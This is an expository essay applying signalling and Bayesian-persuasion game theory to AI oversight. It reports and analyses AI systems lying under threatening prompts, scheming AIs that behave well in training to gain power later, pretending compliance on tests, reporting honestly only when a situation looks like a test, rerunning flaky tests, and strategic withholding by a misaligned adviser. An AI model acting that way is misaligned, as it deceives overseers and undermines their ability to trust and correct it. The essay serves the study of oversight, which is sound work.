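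Even so, the receiver's loss falls to 0.043, compared with 0.083 if he heard nothing and 0.09 if he let the sender decide. Dessein found that a receiver should delegate the decision whenever cheap talk could be informative, but Kartik calculated that if k is at least 1/4, listening is better than delegating at any bias.

A cost of lying can also benefit the sender. The next table uses a bias of 0.04 and gives all costs in the same units as the losses.

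| Arrangement | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss, including the cost of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Best cheap-talk equilibrium | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |
| Burned money that reveals every state | 0 | 0.0416 |
| Lying cost with k = 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0031 |

Burned money informs the receiver fully but costs the sender almost three times as much as cheap talk. With the lying cost, her penalty depends only on the distance between her report and the truth. That distance stays small, and the receiver can believe much more detailed reports.

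### False words and false beliefs

Inflated language is literally false but doesn't mislead a receiver who expects it. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, therefore separate a lying cost from a deception cost. The lying cost grows with the distance between the report and what the official language prescribes, and the deception cost grows with the error in the receiver's beliefs. The language in their model is imperfect, just as a résumé's grades and job titles match a person's ability only roughly.

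Suppose the sender knows the state exactly and wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible. The prescribed report is the state plus random noise, and both have a variance of 1. Their formulas then give these results:

| Weight on lying | Weight on deception | Average overstatement | Share of the variation in the state that the receiver learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
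| 1 | 4 | 0.81 | 95% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.15 | 72% |

A heavier penalty for lying makes the sender stick to the prescribed wording, including its noise. If the heavier penalty is for deception, she corrects for the noise, which is more useful to the receiver even though she exaggerates more. Penalties for false sentences are easier to apply, because an enforcer only has to compare the words with the standard, whereas to penalise deception he has to find out what the receiver believed.

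### A cost of lying or a habit?

In Kartik's model with a small bias, the sender overstates most states by about b/k, where b is her bias and k is the weight she puts on the cost of lying. If k is 1, she adds almost exactly her bias, as the language models in *Truthful AI Advisors* did. This match is weak evidence that the models have any cost of lying, because the explanation works only if k happens to be 1 for every model. They would add half the bias if k were 2, and twice the bias if k were 1/2.

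It also assumes that the models expected the receiver to discount their reports. A sender who expects the receiver to take the number at face value would add b/(1 + k), so adding the full bias b would mean that she has no cost of lying. The models might also have reported the action they were told they wanted without considering the receiver. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by telling the model how the receiver will respond.

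| Explanation | Overstatement if the receiver believes the number | Overstatement if he subtracts the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Lying cost with k = 1 | Half the bias | The bias |
| Strategic, with no lying cost | The bias | Twice the bias |
| Habit of naming the preferred action | The bias | The bias |

For now, habit seems the simplest explanation, especially since it made almost no difference whether the prompt stressed honesty or payoffs.

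Another experiment is also ambiguous about whether models have a cost of lying. *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026) had models choose a secret object in a game of twenty questions. It then split the conversation into parallel branches and checked whether the model denied its object in all of them. The models followed the rules under neutral wording. When the prompt framed the game as a threat to the model's existence, false denials rose to 42% for Qwen-3-235B and about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed at zero for GPT-4o. The Qwen and Gemini results would fit a fixed cost of lying that higher stakes can outweigh, but role-play would explain them equally well. GPT-4o might have a high cost of lying, or it might not respond to this kind of threat.

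In a customer-service benchmark, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that how readily models deceived when they had an incentive differed from how well they could deceive when told to. A model that rarely lies may therefore still be able to lie well.

### Effort that a capable system supplies cheaply

Until recently, a carefully written job application was a costly signal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com. Before language models became common, an application one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised the applicant's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26 did. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models became common, employers valued tailoring far less, and it no longer predicted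 success. Galdin and Silbert also estimated a model of the earlier market and simulated it without written signals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

A signal depends more on the ratio between the two groups' costs than on how high those costs are. If education cost both of Spence's groups a tenth as much, the employer could require ten times as much of it and learn just as much. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, assumes that AI saves weaker applicants more effort and so narrows the gap. Suppose recognition as a strong applicant is worth 1, and AI cuts the cost of a unit of quality from 1 to 0.3 for weak applicants and from 0.5 to 0.2 for strong ones. To deter imitation, the required quality must rise from 1 to about 3.3, which raises strong applicants' cost from 0.50 to 0.67,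 before any charge for the tool. If quality can't go that high, the signal fails. Employers may then turn to evidence that is harder to produce with AI, such as a supervised work trial.

Access to AI can hurt a sender who would rather not use it. In a game from *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024), an AI assistant cuts a professor's cost of writing a strong recommendation from 4 to 1. The employer responds by considering letters with probability 1/6 instead of 2/3, and a strong student's chance of getting the job drops from 1/3 to 1/12. The professor is worse off because she can't commit to writing without the assistant.

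Education in Spence's model reveals ability, but an overseer wants to know what an AI system is trying to achieve. If a misaligned system is as capable as an aligned one, it can write a long and careful report with no more effort. It may also value trust more. If trust is worth 1 to the aligned system and 3 to the misaligned one, the misaligned system will match any effort the aligned one is willing to make.

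A misaligned system might have to do extra reasoning that an aligned one doesn't. *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers a model that behaves well in training as a way to gain power later. Such a model has to work out that good behaviour serves its plan and perhaps look for chances to act on it. In the report's example, this takes at least ten of the fewer than 10,000 sequential steps that a network can perform on one input. The report suggests that this extra reasoning could matter when training selects between the two kinds of model. But an overseer would find it hard to notice an extra tenth of a percent or so of computation from a finished answer, and a model that reasons at length has many more steps available.

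Proof may also be easier for an honest system to produce, at least when the system is admitting a fault. OpenAI argues that a judge can verify one admitted fault more easily than it can search an answer for every possible fault. It also argues that the more blatant and deliberate the misconduct, the easier it should be for the model to provide convincing evidence of it. This makes true confessions easy to believe, but it helps much less with claims of having done nothing wrong, because a guilty system can write those as easily as an innocent one.

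### Penalties that follow detection

Studies of how states signal their intentions distinguish *sunk costs*, which the sender bears whatever happens next, from *tying hands*, where the sender suffers a loss only if it later breaks its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts both ideas from work by the political scientist James Fearon and applies them to states that want to convince rivals they will not use powerful AI against them. Effort spent on a report is a sunk cost. A penalty for a false report works more like tying hands, and it can fall more heavily on a misaligned system than on an aligned one, even if the two are equally capable.

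Suppose a misaligned system gains 1 unit from a false report, the penalty is 5 units, and the overseer detects 30% of false reports. The expected penalty for lying is 1.5 units, which exceeds the gain, so the system does better by telling the truth. If the overseer also wrongly penalises 2% of true reports, an aligned system loses an average of only 0.1 units per report. If he detects just 10% of false reports, the expected penalty for lying falls to 0.5 units, and the misaligned system does better by lying. A penalty above 10 units would deter it, but would also more than double what honest systems lose to the overseer's mistakes.

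The penalty also has to affect what the system does. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), merchants run by language models kept inventing product features when told to be honest, but did it much less when complaints reduced their sales and a note prompted them to reconsider. Retraining or shutdown would deter a system only if it acted to avoid them.

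A capable system may also choose misconduct that the overseer can't detect. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models a test in which the system can comply, defect or pretend. A misaligned system gains most from defecting and least from complying, and the evaluator can't tell pretending from complying. In this game, a penalty can lead such a system to pretend instead of defecting, but no penalty can make it comply, because the expected penalty for pretending is always zero.

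## Senders who cannot lie but choose what to show

An overseer does not need to penalise false reports if the sender can show only verifiable evidence, such as a tamper-proof log or a proof anyone can check. The sender still chooses which evidence to show, and sometimes which evidence to create.

### Why silence gives the sender away

Suppose a seller's product has a quality level from 1 to 5, each equally likely. She knows the quality and can prove it at no cost. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality he expects, so she wants him to expect the highest quality possible. If no seller disclosed anything, he would expect the average and pay 3. Sellers with quality 4 or 5 would then prefer to prove it, which lowers the average among those who stay silent.

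| Sellers still silent | Average quality, which silence earns | Sellers who now prefer to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

The buyer ends up knowing every seller's quality. Sobel credits this *unravelling* argument to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981. With cheap talk the buyer would learn nothing, because every seller would claim a 5. With Spence's education he could learn every seller's quality, but the better sellers would have to spend money or effort on it, which they don't have to do here.

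True but vague statements don't help the seller either. In Sobel's version, she can name any set of qualities that includes the real one, such as "at least 3". The buyer should assume the lowest quality her statement allows, in this case 3, because a seller with a 4 would have said "at least 4".

The accounting researcher Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that unravelling stops early if the sender may have nothing to show. Suppose only half of the sellers have proof of their quality. Those with proof of a 1 or a 2 can withhold it and pass for sellers who have none. Every silent seller then earns about 2.57, even one with a 5 and no proof. If nine sellers in ten have proof, only those with proof of a 1 still withhold it, and silent sellers earn about 1.71. An overseer can therefore infer more from a missing record if he knows that the system must have one. If a coding agent automatically logs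 every test it runs, a missing log is suspicious, but if it logs only some of them, the log may never have existed.

Charging for disclosure has a similar effect. If proof costs 0.6, the steps in the table stop after the sellers with a 3 disclose, because a seller with a 2 would net 1.4 by proving it and gets 1.5 by staying silent.

The sender must also want the receiver to think highly of her and be able to prove that she deserves it. Sobel's pianist can prove that she plays well but not that she plays badly. An AI system that would gain from seeming less capable, perhaps because its overseer restricts capable systems, has the same problem. It can prove that it can do a task, but failing at the task doesn't prove that it can't. The overseer could assume the worst and treat every such system as capable, but then a weak system would have no way to prove him wrong.

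Finally, receivers may be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen. If the buyer in the example valued silence at 2.2, sellers with a 1 or a 2 would both stay silent, and he would overpay them by 0.7 on average.

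Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. An overseer who never learns what a system omitted from its reports also lacks that feedback.

### The prosecutor and the judge

The seller already has her evidence when she decides whether to show it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who chooses how the evidence will be produced. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. (At exactly one half she is indifferent, and the model assumes she convicts.) Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. The judge knows which investigation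 he chose, and he must report the result truthfully.

The prosecutor's best investigation always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and does so in 3/7 of cases if the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the result points to guilt, the judge puts the probability of guilt at exactly one half and convicts.

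| Investigation | Defendants convicted | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Reveals the truth | 30% | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60% | 70% |

The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, and she updates her beliefs correctly. She still convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent. The prosecutor can't get a higher conviction rate, because the judge's posteriors must average out to her prior of 0.3. If a share c of cases ends with a probability of guilt of at least 0.5, the average is at least 0.5c, so c is at most 0.6.

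The judge gains nothing because the investigation changes her verdict only when it accuses someone, and in those cases convicting and acquitting are equally good for her. If an accusation were stronger evidence, the prosecutor could accuse a few more innocent people and she would still convict, so he adds them until the evidence no longer benefits her. The 40 defendants she acquits are all innocent, but she would have acquitted them without the investigation.

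The judge would do better if she could commit to a stricter standard, such as convicting only when she was 90% sure. The prosecutor would then choose an investigation that accused only 1 in 21 innocent defendants, and about 97% of her verdicts would be correct. But she would have to keep to the standard even when he offered evidence that made her 60% sure and she would prefer to convict.

Errors in the judge's reasoning also change what the prosecutor shows her. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways people depart from Bayes' rule. A cautious judge might move only 80% of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. An excitable one might square the strength of the evidence, treating a clue that is twice as likely under guilt as if it were four times as likely. The table shows what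 happens if the prosecutor knows the judge's habit and designs the investigation to suit it.

| Judge | True probability of guilt when she convicts | Defendants convicted | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Moves 80% of the way | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| Squares the evidence | 40% | 76% | 54% |

The cautious judge does better than the correct one because the prosecutor has to give her stronger evidence. The excitable judge does worse than she would have by ignoring the investigation.

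When one AI system monitors another, the judge may be a language model. Cheng and colleagues had models decide cases based on trial transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Without being told how to reason, the models updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires, with predictable deviations. The larger models' probabilities correlated moderately with those calculated from Bayes' rule, and more strongly than the smaller models' did. Cheng and colleagues also trained small models as persuaders. Those that had practised on several kinds of decision-maker shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those that had practised only on Bayesian ones, even when the target was GPT-5-mini.

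The prosecutor has an advantage because he can choose an investigation that never finds out the whole truth. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcomes stay the same even if he sees the result privately and may conceal it, as long as he can't forge it and the judge knows which investigation he ran. She would interpret his silence as a sign of innocence, just as the buyer assumes the worst of a silent seller.

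### How much a misaligned AI would reveal

Yachbes and Tardos apply this model to a misaligned AI that advises a human on many yes-or-no questions at once. The state is a string of n bits, which the AI observes and the human has to guess. The human's payoff is the number of bits guessed correctly. The AI's payoff is the number of bits the human guesses to be 1, whether or not those guesses are correct. The AI commits to a rule for what to reveal, and the human knows the rule.

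For example, suppose the bits record whether each of ten software components is safe, and the AI wants the human to approve as many as possible. Each component has a 30% chance of being safe. A human who heard nothing would reject them all and be right about seven on average. An aligned AI would reveal all ten bits, and the human would be right about every component.

Yachbes and Tardos prove that if the misaligned AI uses a rule that is best for itself, the human's expected number of correct guesses is at most halfway between these two figures, which is 8.5 here. The AI's advice can therefore remove at most half of the errors the human would make on average without it. Someone who relies on the prior alone gets at least half of the bits right on average, so the advice can raise the expected number of correct guesses by a factor of at most 3/2, whereas an aligned AI could sometimes double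 it.

The proof has two steps. For any component,

(1 if the human is right) + (1 if the human approves) ≤ 1 + (1 if the component is safe)

For instance, when the human approves an unsafe component, both sides equal 1. Summing both sides over the ten components, of which three are safe on average, shows that the human's and the AI's expected payoffs can't total more than 13, so the human's highest possible accuracy falls as the AI gets more approvals.

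The other step finds a minimum for the AI's average number of approvals. Suppose the AI draws a fictitious set of ten results at random from the prior and shows it to the human next to the real set, without saying which is which. Both sets are equally likely to be real. If either set marks a component as safe, the human considers the component at least 50% likely to be safe and approves it, since the human again approves in a tie. This happens with probability 1 − 0.7², or 51%, so the AI gets 5.1 approvals on average. The AI's best rule must do at least as well, so the human gets at most 13 − 5.1 = 7.9 correct answers on average. The general bound is looser because it must hold for every prior.

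If the components are independent, the human gains nothing. The AI can treat each one as the prosecutor treats a defendant and get six approvals. The human then gets seven answers right, the same number as by relying on the prior alone. Yachbes and Tardos also show that the gain is small when the components are close to independent.

Correlations between bits can force the AI to reveal more. In one six-bit example, only six strings are possible. The human makes 3.1 correct guesses on average from the prior alone and 3.9 under the AI's best rule, so the ratio is 39/31, or about 1.26. One of the AI's messages leaves only the strings 100101 and 100110 possible. The AI benefits when the human is unsure about the last two bits, because an unsure human guesses 1 for both, but the message also reveals the other four. The largest possible ratio is unknown, but it lies between 39/31 and 3/2.

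The figure of 3/2 is an upper limit on how much a misaligned adviser can help, and the human may gain nothing. It assumes that every question counts equally, that approving an unsafe component is exactly as bad as rejecting a safe one, and that the AI cares only about the number of approvals. Many overseers would consider one missed danger worse than many false alarms, and the bound doesn't apply to them. It also doesn't apply to an AI that cares partly about the truth, which might reveal more.

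Commitment also matters. Suppose the same misaligned AI could prove that a component was safe but could not commit to a reporting rule. A sceptical human would reject every component without a proof, so the AI would prove the safety of each safe one, and the human would get all ten right. Fréchette and colleagues describe this pattern, in which commitment helps a sender who can conceal information but not lie to withhold more.

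### Whether fixed weights are a commitment

Yachbes and Tardos assume that the AI can commit. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) offers a justification for this assumption, based on the fact that a developer fixes the weights (the learned numbers that determine behaviour) of a particular version of a language model before deploying it. The paper models several AI developers competing for influence over a user, who knows how each system will respond at every point in a conversation and decides how to use it accordingly.

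Fixed weights stop the developer from changing the model after seeing a particular case, but the prosecutor's commitment also stops him from misreporting the result when the investigation clears a defendant and he would like to report the opposite. A model with fixed weights may still work out, case by case, which answer would serve its aims, just as a chess program with fixed code chooses each move to suit the position. A model whose fixed rule is to report whatever best serves its aims is a cheap-talk sender.

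The commitment model fits the developer better because a developer, like the prosecutor, can judge a reporting rule by its average effect over many cases. In Collina and colleagues' game, the developers make the commitments, although the paper also allows developers to be AI systems themselves.

Even a binding rule has no effect unless the receiver knows it. Suppose the judge couldn't see how the prosecutor had designed the investigation. If she trusted accusations, he would choose an investigation that accused everyone. She should therefore ignore his accusations, and he would get no convictions. An overseer with access to a language model's weights still can't easily read its reporting rule from them. He can estimate the rule by checking reports in cases where he knows the truth, but the estimate could mislead him, because the rule may be to report honestly only when the situation looks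 like a test.

An overseer might be fairly confident of the rule but not sure that every report follows it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a central bank that follows its official reporting rule with some probability and otherwise publishes whatever the country's leader wants. A firm reading the report can't tell which happened.

The same uncertainty has an abrupt effect in the prosecutor's case. Suppose 80% of reports come from the official investigation, and in the other 20% the prosecutor accuses the defendant regardless of guilt. He can compensate by choosing a more accurate investigation, which accuses 2/7 of innocent defendants instead of 3/7. Counting both kinds of report, 3/7 of innocent defendants are still accused, and he keeps his 60% conviction rate. But if fewer than 4/7 of reports come from the investigation, even a perfect one can't make an accusation credible, and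 the judge acquits everyone. A receiver may therefore see no change in results as a sender becomes less reliable, until the sender's reports are no longer credible.

A sender who can't forge a result may still be able to repeat the experiment. If the prosecutor could secretly run his investigation twice and show only the result he preferred, he could accuse about 67% of innocent defendants. The judge would then put the probability of guilt after an accusation at 39% and acquit. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) finds that when a sender may run several experiments, each favourable result has to be stronger evidence than it would be with commitment. For the judge to convict when the prosecutor has two attempts, each investigation could accuse at most about 24% of innocent defendants. A coding agent that can rerun a flaky test until it passes poses the same problem, and an overseer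 who sees one passing run needs to know how many runs there were.

The paper also proves that a sender can sometimes get as much without commitment as with it, for instance when the receiver has a suitable way to punish the sender. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) shows that enforceable contracts can also substitute for commitment to a reporting rule. The sender can't bind itself to the rule, but it can bind itself to payments that later make following the rule worthwhile. An AI system could use such a contract only if it had something to pay with that it cared about keeping.

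Other commitments come from institutions. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of clinical trials. Major medical journals consider a trial's results only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling patients, and departing from the registered design makes the study invalid. A developer could likewise publish its plan for testing an AI system before running the tests. This would restrict the developer's choice of evidence, but it wouldn't stop the system from behaving differently during the tests than in ordinary use.

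### When an honest adviser makes its user worse off

More information can hurt a receiver, even one who interprets it correctly, when a third party responds to what he might know. In the cases so far it never did, because he could ignore it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that knows the state and wants to help a defender against an attacker.

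Sometimes the AI can't help the defender because both sides hear its advice. Suppose there is treasure in one of two places, and the defender and attacker each search one. If they both find it, they share it. Without advice, each gets half the treasure on average. If the AI privately tells the defender where to look, she gets three quarters. If it announces the location, both go there and she gets half again. Mattsson and colleagues prove a related result about computation. In a broad class of contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, public advice that always lets a defender work out her best strategy also lets an attacker work out his, if he can do any calculation she can.

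In other games, the defender would be better off without the AI, even though it is fully on her side and speaks to her in private. In one such game, the defender must guess which of two equally likely states is true, or decline to guess, while the attacker chooses between two actions, L and R. Each cell gives the defender's payoff and then the attacker's.

| Defender's choice | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
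|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Incorrect guess | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without the AI, a wrong guess is too dangerous, so the defender declines to guess. The attacker's best response is R, and the defender gets 3. An informed AI will tell her the state, because a correct guess is better for her whatever the attacker does. The attacker knows this and switches to L, so she gets only 2. Ignoring the AI wouldn't help, because she would get only 1 once the attacker has chosen L. She is worse off because the attacker knows she has an informed adviser.

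Another example combines this problem with unravelling. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The AI knows which and can't lie, but it can prove the truth publicly.

| Defender | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

If the attacker knows nothing about the defender's strength, a minor attack is best for him and the defender gets 2. An AI that knows the defender is strong has reason to prove it, since this deters the attacker and raises the defender's payoff to 3. But the attacker can then infer from silence that the defender is weak and launch a major attack. The defender gets 3 when she is strong and −10 when she is weak, for an average of −3.5. As with the seller, disclosure in good cases exposes the bad ones, but here the defender loses far more from exposure than she gains from disclosure.

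Mattsson and colleagues point out that the AI could prevent this by committing in advance to say nothing. Without commitment, a promise of silence isn't credible, because the AI would break it whenever the defender turned out to be strong. An AI that decides each case solely in its user's interests can therefore serve her worse than one that follows a strict confidentiality rule. For the rule to work, the attacker also has to know about it and believe it, just as the judge has to know how the prosecutor designed his investigation.

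With these payoffs, the attacker's doubt about what the AI knows can also protect the defender. Suppose the attacker thinks there is only a 60% chance that the AI knows the defender's strength. The AI might now be silent because it has nothing to report, as in Dye's model, and the attacker's best response to silence is again a minor attack. The defender gets 3 when the AI can prove that she is strong and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2.3, which is better than having no AI. If the chance that the AI knows is above two thirds, the attacker responds to silence with a major attack.

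## Several advisers with different biases

If two advisers both know the state, a receiver can check their reports against each other. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1. One adviser wants an action 0.04 above the state, and the other wants an action 0.08 above it. They report at the same time, and the receiver acts on the lower report. If one adviser is honest, the other can't raise the action by exaggerating, and understating would only lower it. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, although neither adviser would reveal every state if she were the only adviser.

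If the advisers' biases are opposed, the receiver has to deter lies in both directions. Suppose the first adviser wants an action 0.2 above the state and reports 0.6, while the second wants an action 0.2 below it and reports 0.5. If the state is 0.5, the first adviser has lied, and she gains from any action between 0.5 and 0.9. If it is 0.6, the second has lied, and she gains from any action between 0.2 and 0.6. To deter both lies, the receiver has to choose an action of at most 0.2 or at least 0.9, which he can justify only if he believes that the state is far from both reports. Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that two advisers with opposed biases can reveal every state if and only if the sizes of their biases add up to at most half the range of possible states.

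He doesn't find these equilibria plausible and proposes a test in which each adviser has a small chance of having observed a random state instead of the true one. If honest advisers sometimes disagree by mistake, the receiver has no reason to conclude that the state is far from both reports. With a one-dimensional state, an equilibrium that reveals every state fails the test if both advisers simply report what they observed. If both biases are large, every fully revealing equilibrium fails.

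Acting on the lower of two reports also fails this test and is open to collusion. The two advisers in the first example could agree to report 0.04 above the truth, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement.

### When one adviser speaks first

In *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), the second of two advisers hears the first one's report before giving her own. No equilibrium then reveals every state. If both advisers are biased in the same direction, the receiver does no better with both than with the more informative one alone. Suppose the state is 0.50 and the first adviser, who has a bias of 0.04, reports 0.54. The second adviser wants 0.58, so she would rather confirm the report of 0.54 than correct it to 0.50.

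A second adviser who leans the other way does help. Advisers are most believable when they report against their bias, as when one who wants a high action admits that the state is low. Suppose again that the biases are 0.2 and −0.2 and that every state is equally likely. With only the first adviser, the receiver's expected loss is at best 0.0608. With both, there is an equilibrium in which the first says whether the state is below 0.067 and, if it isn't, the second says whether it is above 0.933. The receiver then chooses 0.033, 0.5 or 0.967, and his expected loss falls to 0.0543. At the lower boundary the first adviser wants 0.267, which is halfway between 0.033 and 0.5, so she has no reason to lie.

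The gain is modest, about 11%. Krishna and Morgan find that when the biases are opposed, a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can even lead to full revelation.

### Asking each adviser the right question

Most decisions have more than one part, and two advisers may be biased about different parts. Suppose a minister has to set spending on roads and on clinics. A road builder wants 2 million more for roads than the country needs, and a hospital group wants 2 million more for clinics, but neither is biased about the other's area. The minister asks the road builder only about clinics and the hospital group only about roads, and believes both answers. Each adviser's answer affects only the spending on which it wants what the minister wants, so both tell the truth. This would work equally well if each wanted 200 million more.

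Battaglini (2002), in the published version of the paper, proved that two advisers can reveal the state for almost any pair of biases, however large. The questions have to be more complicated if the biases are not so neatly divided. Suppose the road builder wants 2 million more for roads and 1 million more for clinics, while the hospital group wants 1 million more for roads and 3 million more for clinics. The minister needs questions that let each adviser move the decision only at right angles to its own bias. He can get them by using each adviser's bias as the weights in the other's question:

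- the road builder reports roads + 3 × clinics
- the hospital group reports 2 × roads + clinics

If the country needs 10 million for roads and 4 million for clinics, the honest answers are 22 and 24, and no other budget fits both. If the road builder says 27 instead, the minister concludes that the country needs 9 million for roads and 6 million for clinics. The road builder would prefer 12 million and 5 million. The squared distance between that ideal and the minister's budget is 5 if the road builder tells the truth and 10 if it says 27. Lying in the other direction is no better.

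Every pair of answers fits exactly one budget, so the minister never has to interpret contradictory answers, and the equilibrium passes Battaglini's test. This approach fails if the two biases lie along the same line, because both advisers would then be answering the same question. The minister must also know the direction of each bias, though not its size. If the road builder in the simpler example secretly wanted 0.1 million more for clinics, it would overstate the need for clinics by that amount.

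Collusion is also harder than it was with a single number. In the simpler example, the road builder could agree to overstate the need for clinics by 1 million if the hospital group did the same for roads. Each adviser's squared loss would fall from 4 to 2. But if the hospital group kept its side of the deal, the road builder could cut its own loss to 1 by telling the truth about clinics. Battaglini proves that, with squared losses, at least one adviser would want to break any agreement that both prefer to honesty. The scheme would still fail if the advisers could bind themselves to such an agreement.

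Battaglini applied his result to the US Congress. If policy has several dimensions, even committees with extreme preferences can be informative. Earlier models with one-dimensional states implied that a committee gives useful advice only if its preferences are close to those of the whole chamber, but the political scientist Keith Krehbiel, who favoured this view, found a significant ideological bias in a third of committees.

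### Answers that don't fit together

The minister's scheme assumes that spending can take any value, including negative ones. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) shows how the scheme can fail without that assumption. Suppose a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education and a right-wing analyst wants too much for the military, so the policymaker asks the left-wing analyst about the military and the right-wing analyst about education. The right shares are 50% for education, 40% for the military and 10% for healthcare. If the left-wing analyst truthfully reports 40% for the military but the right-wing analyst claims that education needs 70%, the two answers add up to 110%. The policymaker knows that someone lied but not who, so she needs a response that wouldn't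 reward either analyst for lying.

In this case she can respond by spending everything on healthcare, which is bad for both. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that if the biases can be arbitrarily large and the possible states are bounded, full revelation requires a common punishment of this kind. If the set of possible states has a smooth boundary, like a disc, such a punishment exists only if the advisers' biases point in exactly the same direction. But if the biases are small enough that their sizes add up to at most half the greatest distance between two states, full revelation is always possible.

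A small mistake can trigger such a punishment. If the true needs of education and the military add up to 100%, an honest analyst who overestimates one of them by one point would cause the policymaker to spend everything on healthcare. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also consider equilibria in which a tiny disagreement can't cause a large change in the receiver's beliefs. On a two-dimensional set with a smooth boundary, unless the biases point in the same direction, no such equilibrium is fully revealing, however small they are.

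Two advisers can still be much better than one. Ambrus and Takahashi show that, under mild conditions, if the advisers' biases are not exactly opposed, the best of these equilibria conveys at least a fixed amount of information no matter how large the biases become. This is not guaranteed with a single adviser. Levy and Razin (2007), in *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, point out that what she says about one dimension often reveals something about the others, which gives her a reason to distort it. In some of these cases, the information she conveys approaches zero as her bias grows.

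Advisers' mistakes do less damage than Battaglini's test might suggest. *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) shows that if the set of states is large enough, some equilibria come arbitrarily close to full revelation as the advisers' errors become rarer. A single round of direct talk is enough when an adviser usually sees the exact state and occasionally a random one, but the result uses a mediator when she always sees a value slightly off the true one. Wolitzky considers full revelation an extreme standard and expects that several senders would more realistically reveal part of what they know. He adds that there seems to be little work on this.

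### Competing AI providers

Collina and colleagues ask whether a user could get good advice from several AI systems even if none of them is aligned with her. Unlike the advisers above, the AI providers in their model have committed to rules for what they report, and the user knows those rules.

The main example is a doctor who consults AI systems built or sponsored by drug companies. Each system favours good outcomes for the patient but also favours its own company's drug. In the table, the patient's benefit depends on the drug, and each system's payoff equals that benefit, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its company's drug.

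| Prescription | Benefit to the patient | Company A's AI | Company B's AI | Company C's AI | Average of the three AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Drug B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Drug C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Each AI favours its own company's drug, so none is a reliable guide to the best treatment. But every drug has one maker, so the average across the AIs is the patient's benefit plus 0.1 for every drug, and the preferences cancel out when the drugs are compared.

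The general condition, which Collina and colleagues call *approximate market alignment*, is that some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs comes close to the user's payoff:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

This has to hold for every action a and state y. Here u is the user's payoff, U₁ to Uₖ are the payoffs of the k AIs, and the weights w₁ to wₖ are at least zero and add up to 1. The user doesn't have to know the weights. The constant c can take any value, because adding the same amount to every payoff changes nobody's choices. In the doctor's case, the weights are 1/3 each, c is −0.1 and the error ε is zero.

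Collina and colleagues prove three results from this condition.

| How the user behaves | What else the result assumes | What she gets in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| She talks to all the AIs and responds in the best possible way | An aligned AI could teach her exactly which action is best | At most 2ε less than an aligned AI would give her |
| She talks to all of them, honestly reports her current estimates, and chooses better actions more often but not always | What she knows and what the AIs know overlap, so that each is less useful once she has the other | Close to the best possible outcome, with further losses for errors in her estimates and choices |
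| She evaluates all of them and then uses only the best one | Nothing more | At most 2ε less than an aligned AI would give her |

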